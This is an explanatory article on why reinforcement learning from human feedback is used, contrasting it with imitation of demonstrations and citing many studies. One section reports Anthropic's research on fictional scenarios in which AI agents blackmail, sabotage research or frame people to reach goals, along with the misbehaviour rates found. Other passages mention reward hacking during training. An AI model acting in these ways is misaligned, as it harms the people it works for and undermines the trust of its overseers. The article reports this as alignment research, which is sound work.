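# Why reinforcement learning from human feedback is needed: training for qualities that have no answer key

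## What kind of target does the quality have?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it mainly on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People compare answers and choose the better one, a second model learns to give answers scores that predict those choices, and further training adjusts the language model until its answers score higher. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method to goals that are hard to specify. Most people can tell a helpful answer from an unhelpful one, but nobody can write an answer key that would let a computer grade every possible answer. Developers can try simpler methods first, so the lack of a key does not by itself show that reinforcement learning is necessary.

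### How a language model produces text and learns

A language model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used GPT-2, which had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, and adds it to the text. It runs the model again and repeats these steps until it draws a token that marks the end.

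Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is", and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 and "a" a probability of 0.1. Most runs will continue with "Paris", but about one in ten will continue with "a", and the rest of the answer then has to follow from "a". Two runs from the same prompt can therefore end in quite different answers.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$,

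$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

If "Paris" has probability 0.8 and the end marker after it has probability 0.5, the one-word answer has probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The symbol $\pi$ stands for the policy, the usual name for the model when viewed as a probability distribution over answers.

These probabilities come from pretraining. Developers run the model over a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and at each position compare its probabilities with the token that really came next. The comparison gives a loss, a number that shrinks as the predictions improve. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write out the standard choice, the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed text:

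$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}).$$

Here $s_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, often billions of adjustable numbers. A token to which the model gave probability 0.25 adds about 1.39 to the loss, while one given probability 0.5 adds about 0.69. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. Training moves every parameter a small step in the opposite direction to the gradient, and repeats this many times. The procedure works because the text is fixed and the loss depends smoothly on the parameters.

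A pretrained model continues text, so it may not answer a question it is given. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that GPT-3 could follow "What is the capital of France?" with "(2 points)", as though the question came from an exam paper. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B, a much later and stronger pretrained model, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced "George W. Bush" and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a version of the same model with further training, gave the name and the dates of both terms, then stopped.

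The cheapest way to get from the one behaviour to the other is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect demonstrations, which are example answers by people or stronger models, and train the model to imitate them, using the same loss as before. They usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so that training raises the probability of only the answer's tokens.

### RLHF in outline

The standard recipe for RLHF has three stages. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) were the first to apply it to instructions of every kind, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They began with supervised fine-tuning of GPT-3 on demonstrations that hired labellers wrote for about 13,000 prompts. The labellers then ranked alternative outputs for 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used these rankings to train a reward model that scores any answer. In the last stage, the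 language model answered 31,000 prompts without human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to raise its average score. Developers normally add a KL penalty, which discourages the language model from moving far from where it started this stage.

The method predates ChatGPT. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train systems on tasks where "we can only recognize the desired behavior, but not necessarily demonstrate it". They worked with simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. With 900 such comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, a simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips, even though it was unclear how anyone would have written a formula for that behavior.

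Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to language. They used 5,000 comparisons to train GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and people preferred the results to the untuned model's 86% of the time. Summarization went less well. Training on 60,000 comparisons produced what the researchers called "smart copiers", models that copied whole sentences from the article. Labellers liked these summaries, possibly because checking for copied sentences was a quick way to judge accuracy. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained and monitored their labellers much more closely. People preferred the summaries from their smaller feedback-trained model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had learned from demonstrations alone.

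The method then became famous when Ouyang and colleagues reported that labellers preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. This is weaker evidence for reinforcement learning than it seems, because the smaller model had gone through all three stages and GPT-3 through none, so the demonstrations may account for much of the preference. The comparison in the summarisation study is better evidence of what reinforcement learning adds.

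OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and said it had trained the model with the same method, with small changes in data collection. RLHF has since become one part of a longer process. Lambert divides current practice into supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences (which includes RLHF) and reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. For several recent models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, developers trained separate specialist models and then trained a single final model to match them.

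### Keys, demonstrations and judgements

Before choosing among these methods, a developer has to ask what kind of target the wanted quality offers.

Some qualities have an answer key, meaning a reference or test that a computer can use to mark any answer right or wrong. Sums have one, and so do programs that must pass a set of tests. The game of Go has one too, since CSET points out that it is easy to write code that determines who won.

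Other qualities have no convenient test, but people can demonstrate them. For example, an insurance company that wants letters in its house format can supply a few hundred good ones. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, advises developers to stay with supervised fine-tuning for a format, a tone or a fixed procedure, because imitation is faster, cheaper and much more stable.

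That leaves qualities that people can only judge, such as helpfulness or the soundness of three pages of advice. CSET considers it nearly impossible to program a reward for following instructions without producing harmful output. As an analogy, it points out that someone who cannot dance may still be able to tell a good dancer from a bad one. Liu and colleagues likewise observe that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

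People can do more than judge helpfulness, though. Ouyang's labellers wrote thousands of helpful answers, but they could not write a set of examples that establishes what helpfulness requires in a new case. Verma describes a model that had learned to use a search engine from expert examples, many of which showed a second search after poor results. On a real question, it ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. The examples had taught it what searching looks like, but not when another search is worthwhile.

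The line between qualities that can be demonstrated and qualities that must be judged is also blurred. Verma counts tone among the things to imitate, while Liu and colleagues list it with politeness and creativity as something no single "correct" response can specify. Both can be right, because a bank can demonstrate its formal register, but someone has to judge whether a frightened customer needs warmth or brevity.

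In a large share of ordinary use, quality has to be judged because there is no answer key. Ouyang and colleagues sorted the prompts that customers sent to OpenAI's models and found that 45.6% were for open-ended writing. Brainstorming, chat, rewriting and summarising brought the total to 76%. Classification, extraction and questions about a supplied text, where a key is easiest to imagine, made up 8%. These figures describe customers in 2022, before coding agents brought in far more work that a program can check.

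People's judgements of a quality can be consistent enough to train on even when it has no answer key. When Ziegler and colleagues chose the best of four outputs themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A model can learn from that level of agreement, though it is far too low for the choices to serve as an answer key.

Correctness, which sounds like the natural home of answer keys, turns up in every class:

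| Request | What "correct" means | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply 17 by 24 | The result is 408 | Answer key |
| Write a function that sorts a list | The code passes the tests | Answer key, as good as the tests |
| Record a case in the clinic's usual form | The note follows the clinic's practice | Demonstration |
| Summarise a long post | The summary adds nothing false and omits nothing important | Judgement |
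| Advise on leaving a job | The reasoning holds and covers the risks that matter | Judgement |

A single answer can also combine qualities that have an answer key with qualities that don't. Liu and colleagues give an example from a set of human comparisons. A user asks who the president of South Africa is, and one model answers "Jacob Zuma". The preferred answer names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the user should check a recent source. A grader can check the name against a key, at least for a given date, but there is no key for the value of the added caution.

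### Two separate reasons for reinforcement learning

The usual case for RLHF runs two reasons together. One is that no key exists, so the score has to come from people. The other is that the score, wherever it comes from, arrives only after the model has sampled an answer. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, set the two training objectives side by side, which makes the second reason easier to see:

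$$\text{imitation:}\quad \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

$$\text{reinforcement learning:}\quad \max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. In imitation, the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$ both come from a fixed dataset $D$. In reinforcement learning, only $x$ comes from the dataset. The model produces $y$, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of the finished answer.

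This problem arises even in mathematics, which has an answer key. Suppose a model writes two hundred tokens of working on 17 × 24 and ends with the wrong answer, 398. The whole attempt scores zero. The key does not contain the working that the model should have written or show which line went wrong. Ordinary differentiation also cannot propagate the score back through the random sampling that produced the text.

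*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the clearest case. The researchers gave a pretrained model no demonstrations of reasoning. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program compared the model's final result on a math problem with the known answer, or ran its code against test cases, and a simpler rule checked the layout. Training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the share of problems the model solved in a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

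The same company had no answer key for helpfulness, so for the finished R1 model it trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers, judged by another language model rather than by people. It used this learned score only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training led to reward hacking, where the score rises but the quality it should measure does not. R1 therefore went through reinforcement learning on both kinds of target, and its developers trusted the learned score much less than the key.

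Answer keys also have limits. A program may check the wrong thing. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly right answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. A model also learns nothing from a problem it always fails or always solves, since every attempt gets the same score. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

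Success on mathematics is therefore evidence that reinforcement learning can use a score that arrives late. RLHF also needs human judgements to make a good enough score, and success on mathematics is no evidence that they do.

### The claim to test

The case for RLHF rests on the claim that demonstrations alone are not enough to train a model for a quality that people can judge but that has no answer key. Many developers have doubted this. Lambert recalls that "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" was a common phrase in 2023, and considers the evidence against it obvious by now.

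A developer who tests the claim meets three independent obstacles. First, example answers show what to write but not which departures from them matter. Second, a written formula has to capture a quality that people recognise more easily than they define. Third, if comparisons are used to produce a score instead, that score is computed after the model samples an answer, and the ordinary gradient cannot pass back through sampling to the model. If imitation were sufficient, the developer could stop there. If a formula worked, nobody would need to collect comparisons. If there is a way to train on comparisons without scoring fresh samples, human feedback may be necessary where reinforcement learning is not.

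## Training on example answers: what imitation teaches and what it misses

Supervised fine-tuning applies the pretraining loss to demonstrations. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstrated answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Each term in the sum depends only on the probability that the model gives to the token in the demonstration. Every token has the same weight, regardless of its meaning or how much an error in it would matter to a reader.

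Suppose a demonstrated biography gives a person's birth year and then mentions a small house. If the model gives the right year a probability of 0.2, and we count the year as one token, that token adds −ln 0.2 = 1.61 nats to the loss (nats are the units used with natural logarithms). If the model also gives "small" a probability of 0.2 because it gives "little" a higher one, that token adds the same amount. Writing "little" would do no harm, but a wrong year would misinform the reader. The training objective doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym, which Stiennon and colleagues give as one reason why maximizing likelihood is not the same as maximizing quality.

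The two losses differ in how far training can reduce them. If every demonstration gives the same year, the model can bring the loss on that token close to zero. But if half the writers say "small" and half say "little", the best possible model gives each word a probability of 0.5, and a loss of 0.69 nats remains. With unlimited data and a large enough model, the model would learn the right probabilities for both tokens, and the equal weighting would not matter. It matters when the model cannot fit everything, because saving 0.01 nats on each of 199 ordinary tokens lowers the total loss by 1.99 nats, more than becoming certain of the year would.

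### Copying good and poor answers alike

Now suppose that 70% of the demonstrations for some kind of request are good and 30% are poor, and let $p$ be the probability that the model answers well. Treating "good" and "poor" as the only two answers, the average loss is

$$\ell(p) = -0.7 \ln p - 0.3 \ln(1-p).$$

The loss reaches its minimum of 0.61 at $p = 0.7$. At $p = 0.9$ it is 0.76, so training would push a model that already answers well 90% of the time down to 70%. If good answers instead scored 1 and poor ones 0, the average score would be $p$, and the model that maximized it would always answer well.

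The general rule behind the example is that the average loss equals a constant, which depends only on the data, plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, call this the forward KL:

$$\mathrm{KL}(D \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_y D(y \mid x) \log \frac{D(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}.$$

If demonstrators sometimes give an answer and the model's probability for it approaches zero, the divergence grows without limit. The model therefore has to cover everything the demonstrators do, including their bad habits, a behaviour researchers call mode covering.

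Developers have two simple remedies. They can remove poor demonstrations before training, but someone has to assess each one, which already brings human judgement into the method. They can also lower the sampling temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely. Temperature $\tau$ usually raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to one. At $\tau = 0.25$, a 70/30 split becomes roughly 97/3. Stiennon and colleagues sampled from all their models at temperature zero, so the imitation models in their comparison already had this advantage.

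A low temperature favours the most common answer, which may not be a good one. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are good but consist of seven different replies at 10% each, while the other 30% are all the same poor stock phrase. The stock phrase is then the most likely single answer, and a temperature near zero can select it every time. Advice and open-ended writing are especially prone to this problem because good answers to the same request differ so much.

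### One target, and nothing marked as bad

A request for a condolence note has many good answers, but a demonstration supplies only one. Jiang and colleagues rewrite the supervised gradient as a reinforcement-learning gradient. In this form, an answer that matches the demonstration exactly gets a score of $1/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and every other answer gets zero, even an equally kind note that is worded differently.

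This is less damaging in practice than it sounds, because the model also learns from other prompts, whose demonstrations make other choices. It is still a real weakness in theory. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) considers questions with several correct answers, any of which would do, where the learner sees only one answer per question. Maximising likelihood can fail in this setting, but another method learns from the same kind of demonstrations to answer nearly as well as the demonstrator, so some of the trouble that people blame on demonstrations comes from the loss function. The method assumes only that the rule for what counts as correct comes from a limited set of candidates, whereas earlier analyses assumed that the demonstrator's whole way of choosing among correct answers was simple.

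Demonstrations also contain no answers marked as bad. Because probabilities sum to one, raising the demonstrated token's probability by 0.1 lowers the total for all other tokens by 0.1, but the loss is the same whether that 0.1 comes from a harmless alternative or a harmful one. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) tested this kind of training on Mistral-7B, a small open model, using 6,615 multiple-choice questions paired with their correct answers. Accuracy rose only modestly. The correct answers became more likely, but training did not sharply separate them from the most likely wrong ones. Wrong options tend to share the topic and form of right ones, which may be why they became more likely too.

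It is tempting to get bad examples for free by treating the model's own answers as inferior to the demonstrations. A method called SPIN does this. Swamy and colleagues prove that, in its linear version, the average update is exactly the same as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The reason is short:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

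If training tries to lower the probability of all the model's own answers equally, the changes cancel out on average, because the probabilities must still sum to one. The model's answers add information here only when someone or something separates the better ones from the worse.

### Can an imitator beat its demonstrators?

People often say that an imitator can at best equal its demonstrator. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, work out when this is true. They suppose that $k$ experts answer each question with distributions $f_1, \dots, f_k$, and that the training data draws on them equally. With unlimited data, the best imitator is their average:

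$$\hat f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x).$$

A model that imitates experts gets an average score equal to the average of the experts' scores, so it can never beat the best of them. Consistent with this, labellers in the study by Stiennon and colleagues gave the top mark for overall quality to 23% of the human-written summaries and 20% of those from a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate them.

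Sampling at a lower temperature can make an imitator better than the people it imitates, because it works as a majority vote. If three chess players each blunder in a different third of positions and otherwise choose the same best move, then two of the three play the best move in any position. An imitator that samples from their average plays that move two thirds of the time, as each player does, while one that always picks the most probable move never blunders.

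Zhang and colleagues tested this by training models with 50 million parameters to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, leaving out players above a chosen rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions, which fits the theory if weak players lose mostly through occasional blunders. However, the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. The researchers attributed this to less variety in the moves that players in that dataset chose.

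Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this averaging-out of mistakes "skill denoising". They describe two other ways a model can outperform its sources. In "skill selection", the model draws on whichever source is good at the task. In "skill generalization", it combines what different sources supply. In experiments with simulated experts, they found that several kinds of diversity in the data help models outperform their sources.

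A model trained by imitation can therefore sometimes outperform its demonstrators. But the vote is less useful for qualities that people can only judge than it is in chess, because it removes the mistakes of individual demonstrators but keeps the ones they share. If most labellers answer a frightened customer too coldly, the most probable answer will also be too cold. Zhang and colleagues say that denoising is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

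### Errors that compound

During supervised fine-tuning, the model predicts each token after text a demonstrator wrote, but in use it continues text it generated itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) credits Bengio and colleagues with formalising it in 2015. The paper also describes Yann LeCun's 2023 version of the problem, in which each token is wrong with probability $e$, so an answer of $n$ tokens is entirely right with probability $(1-e)^n$. For $e = 0.01$, the probability of an entirely right answer is 13% at 200 tokens and 0.004% at 1,000.

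This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nothing later repairs them. *Beyond Exponential Decay* replies that taking the most common answer from several samples makes models more accurate at reasoning. If errors accumulated as uniformly as the formula implies, more samples would only produce more failures.

A more careful version of the worry comes from robotics, where a self-driving car that drifts slightly reaches positions no demonstrator was ever in. Ross and Bagnell gave the standard analysis in 2010. Suppose a task has $H$ steps worth up to one point each, and at each step along the expert's path the imitator departs from the expert with probability $\varepsilon$. After the first departure, it may lose every remaining point. The chance of a first departure at any given step is at most $\varepsilon$, there are $H$ such steps, and at most $H$ points are at stake, so

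$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \le \varepsilon H^2,$$

where $J$ is the average total score, $\pi^\star$ the expert and $\hat\pi$ the imitator. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound allows a loss of 10 points out of 100 when $H = 100$. When $H = 1{,}000$, it allows the loss of all 1,000.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, accept that this bound is tight, since Ross and Bagnell constructed a problem with just three states where the loss really does grow this way. They question whether it describes training with the logarithmic loss. The old argument starts from the average error per step and multiplies by the number of steps. But the logarithmic loss on a sequence is the negative log-probability of the whole sequence, so training estimates the distribution over complete answers directly. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they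 prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R \cdot \frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model could represent, and $R$ is the largest possible total score. The bound does not depend directly on $H$. If people give a finished answer one score between 0 and 1, then $R = 1$ and the bound is the same for a paragraph and for ten pages. Imitating experts who vary their answers, as human writers do, takes more data because the bound shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, but with $R$ fixed it still does not depend on length. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, performance did not get worse on longer tasks. The results for generated text were broadly similar, though the researchers call them more nuanced.

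The proof assumes that the model uses the same parameters at every step, which is true of language models, and that it can represent the expert exactly, which is much more doubtful. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study what happens when the second assumption fails, in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. Even if some available model is within a small squared distance $\varepsilon^2$ of the expert, next-token training can produce one whose squared distance is of order $\varepsilon^2 H$, so the error again depends on length. They also prove that no loss that adds up separate terms for each token can avoid this in general. A small model that imitates a large one cannot represent its expert exactly, and neither can any model that imitates people who could see something it cannot, such as a customer's earlier letters.

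In theory, therefore, errors can compound but don't have to, and experiments do find some compounding. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, and asked them to keep a running total as they received one word at a time. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but in more than half of its runs even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns. The researchers then edited the earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals, and accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. Larger models were no less affected, but models that wrote out their reasoning first were not affected by earlier mistakes. All these models had already been through several kinds of training, so the experiment shows that earlier errors lead to later ones, but not that imitation is the cause. *From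 Architecture to Output* (2026) found a similar effect within single answers. Changing a wrong statement that a model had already made cut the share of answers with later errors from 92.5% to 48.1%. Oddly, it made no detectable difference whether the replacement was true.

The traditional fix is to let the learner act, see where it ends up, and teach it how to recover from there. Reinforcement learning provides this practice, since the model trains on its own text. Swamy and colleagues doubt that such practice can explain why reinforcement learning succeeds with language. A car that has drifted can steer back to the middle of the lane, but a language model can only add tokens, so a false sentence stays in the answer once the model has written it.

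How much this objection matters depends on what people are scoring. If they score only the final result, a model can write "that is wrong" in its rough working and carry on. There is good evidence that reinforcement learning improves this skill. In *Steepest Paths First* (2026), researchers changed one digit in a model's reasoning and let it continue. Among continuations that did not openly announce a correction, the share that recovered rose from 7.8% before reinforcement learning to between 40% and 46% after it. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) gave two models the same 191 histories containing a failed call to a software tool. The model trained with reinforcement learning fixed the call 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the one without it. Neither experiment included a model trained to imitate demonstrations of recovery, so they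 don't show whether imitation could have taught the same skill. The objection mostly holds for a condolence note, because apologizing for a clumsy sentence doesn't stop the note from being clumsy.

### The case for imitation

Demonstrations can achieve a great deal despite these limits. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model, LIMA, on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and Jiang and colleagues describe the result as comparable to much larger models. Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gets almost all of its knowledge and ability from pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style to use with people. If so, a small set of excellent demonstrations should be enough.

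Later work supports the claim about small, excellent datasets better than the claim about style. The strongest evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop models from misbehaving in fictional scenarios where an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials. They used Claude to generate tens of thousands of similar scenarios, and trained the model to imitate about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. The rate fell only to 15%, even though every example showed the right behaviour in a situation much like the test.

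They then gave the model extra instructions about ethics while it generated the answers, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant's actions were as good as before, but its answers now explained the values behind them. Training on these answers brought the rate down to 3%. A third dataset used situations entirely unlike those in the test. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and the assistant gives a thoughtful reply.

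| Demonstrations | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None (Claude Sonnet 4 as released) | – | 22% |
| Good actions in similar scenarios | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with reasons given | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with reasons given | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The model trained on the advice data also did better on a broader automated audit than the models trained on scenarios resembling the test. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%. All of these examples were formatted as chats with an assistant, so such a difference is hard to explain by style alone.

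The results also show that demonstrations can include options marked as bad. For example, an answer can consider blackmail and explain why it would be wrong. The supervised loss is unchanged, but such examples give the model more information about what to avoid and why.

Kutasov and colleagues also ran experiments with documents instead of chats. They trained a pretrained model on texts about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, and then on ordinary conversations. In the best case, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

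Every run described so far was supervised, and the document runs used next-token prediction. The team chose supervised training because it was quicker to experiment with, and says that reinforcement learning on the same prompts had similar effects. In a separate test, it applied reinforcement learning to four versions of a smaller model, and the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through that training.

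This makes *Teaching Claude Why* good evidence that supervised training can change behaviour in new situations, but weaker evidence that developers could do without human feedback. Claude Sonnet 4 had already been through RLHF before the chat experiments began, and the demonstrations also came from Claude models, so earlier feedback had partly shaped the examples. The document runs started from a pretrained model, but the conversations that followed came from Anthropic's reinforcement-learning data. The team says its methods do not replace good reinforcement learning. However, when the researchers chose transcripts using the preference model from their RLHF process, the results were worse than with a simple check that the assistant had behaved well. They think the preference model was poorly calibrated for such situations.

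### What to expect from demonstrations

A developer who has a few thousand good demonstrations can expect the model to pick up their format and tone, and to answer familiar requests about as well as the demonstrators would. Demonstrations that give reasons may generalize better than ones that show only the right answer. The loss is not a reliable sign of when training has stopped helping, because it measures how well the model predicts the demonstrators' words and can keep falling after readers stop seeing any improvement.

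A better check is to sample perhaps sixteen answers to each of several dozen new prompts and ask people to compare them. If all sixteen are poor, the model probably lacks the knowledge or skill, and better demonstrations are a sensible fix. If people consistently find a few excellent answers among mediocre ones, the model can already produce good answers but does so too rarely. Training on more demonstrations of similarly mixed quality will tend to reproduce that mix, whereas the comparisons show which answers should become more common.

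Compounding errors need a different test, in which the developer has the model finish an answer that a person began and compares that ending with the one the model writes after its own opening. If the ending is much better after the person's opening, the model's earlier text is making its later text worse, and examples of recovering from a bad start may help.

Requests unlike the demonstrations are also worth testing. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, and the model's rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations very different from those scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on the scenarios.

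## Example answers and factual correctness: how imitation can teach guessing

Anthropic's demonstrations were about conduct, but when an answer depends on facts, training can teach a model to make things up even if every demonstration is correct. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports one of his examples, in which a fine-tuning dataset asks for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo and gives the answer "Solo". If the model learned that fact in pretraining, the example teaches it to answer such questions from what it has stored, but otherwise it teaches the model to produce a film title when it has none stored.

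The person who writes the demonstration cannot tell which lesson the model will take from it, because nobody has a list of the facts a model knows. (A model counts as knowing a fact if it states it reliably when people ask in several ways.)

Goldberg (2023) worked out Schulman's argument in more detail in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. Goldberg had wondered why imitation should not be enough, and was never very convinced by the usual objection that a demonstration shows only one of many good wordings. Schulman's argument seemed stronger to Goldberg, though it applies to fewer tasks. It concerns questions that the model has to answer from memory, where an honest reply is sometimes "I don't know". Summaries and translations are excluded because the prompt supplies the facts, and Goldberg sets creative writing aside too.

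When a demonstration contains a fact the model lacks, training can lower the loss in two ways. The model may memorize the answer to that question, which is harmless but helps little with other questions. Or it may learn to answer any question about a film with a confident title. Developers want fine-tuning to generalize, but generalizing this pattern teaches the model to guess. Goldberg summarizes the problem by saying that supervised training "teaches the model to lie".

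As an invented example, suppose that before fine-tuning a model gives the right title 30% of the time, a wrong title 50% of the time and "I don't know" 20% of the time. The demonstrators looked up every answer, so no demonstration contains "I don't know", and training pushes the probability of that reply toward zero. If its 20% is divided among the titles in proportion to their original probabilities, the model will be right 37.5% of the time and wrong 62.5% of the time, which will look like an improvement to anyone who measures only accuracy.

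Adding "I don't know" to the demonstrations doesn't solve the problem, because the trainer has to decide which questions should get that answer. If the model knows the answer to one of them, the example trains it to withhold what it knows. A trainer could have the model decline certain kinds of question, such as all questions about people, but Goldberg calls this "a very weak proxy" for abstaining when the model doesn't know the answer.

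The same mismatch arises when developers train a model on another model's answers, as many did in 2023 with ChatGPT's. A small model then learns to give ChatGPT's confident answers without having the facts behind them, and may also copy its refusals on questions that the small model could have answered. Schulman predicted that models trained this way would hallucinate (state plausible falsehoods) more often.

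### Does fine-tuning teach the fact or the habit?

Goldberg wrote that the argument "provably holds", but the post contains no proof, and readers challenged one of its assumptions in the comments. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so it could teach the missing fact. A model that has learned the title *Solo* will answer correctly next time, as if the title had been in its pretraining data.

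*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that this happens often. A model needs a lot of evidence to learn a new fact reliably, and fine-tuning datasets are small compared with pretraining datasets. Each missing fact may appear only once, while nearly every example teaches the model to answer confidently.

Another reader objected that Ouyang and colleagues had found the opposite, with less hallucination after supervised fine-tuning than after RLHF. However, they measured hallucination on tasks such as summarizing, where the prompt supplies the facts, and Goldberg's argument does not apply to such tasks.

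A rival explanation, forgetting, is harder to dismiss. In this account, which Becker and colleagues cite from 2026 work by Kaplan and colleagues, training on new facts interferes with the facts a model already holds, so the model makes more mistakes even if it has learned no habit of guessing. Under both explanations, a model should hallucinate less if its demonstrations contain only facts it knows.

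### Removing what the model cannot recall

It is well established that fine-tuning a model on facts it does not know increases its hallucinations. Gekhman and colleagues showed this in 2024 in controlled tests on short factual questions. Becker and colleagues looked for the same effect in ordinary instruction data, where one answer may contain a dozen claims. They trained Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, on 3,468 prompts and human-written answers from a public collection called Open Assistant.

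Their method, Recall Rewrite, splits each demonstration into single claims. For every claim that depends on knowledge, a stronger model writes five questions, and the pretrained model answers each of them twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. About 79% of the claims passed. The stronger model then rewrote each demonstration without the claims that failed, or replaced it with a refusal if too little was left.

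The researchers tested the trained models on 500 biographies and on WildHalu, a set of 500 real-world subjects, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. An automatic checker looked for evidence for each claim. On WildHalu, the share of supported claims rose from 76.6% after ordinary fine-tuning to 84.2% after Recall Rewrite. On the biographies, it rose from 36.0% to 56.2%.

Much of this came from the model writing less. Refusals rose from 2 to 55 on WildHalu and from 4 to 252 on the biographies, where the model declined about half of the requests. The number of supported claims fell from 8,059 to 6,157 on WildHalu and from 5,061 to 2,561 on the biographies.

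Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm the false claims do. Judging from the biography figures, unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000, a much steeper drop than in supported claims. The biographies the model did write contained about ten supported claims each, as before, while the unsupported ones fell from about eighteen to eight. The model had mostly stopped writing about people it had little information about, and the researchers found that nearly all the refusals concerned subjects on which the ordinary model had produced made-up claims.

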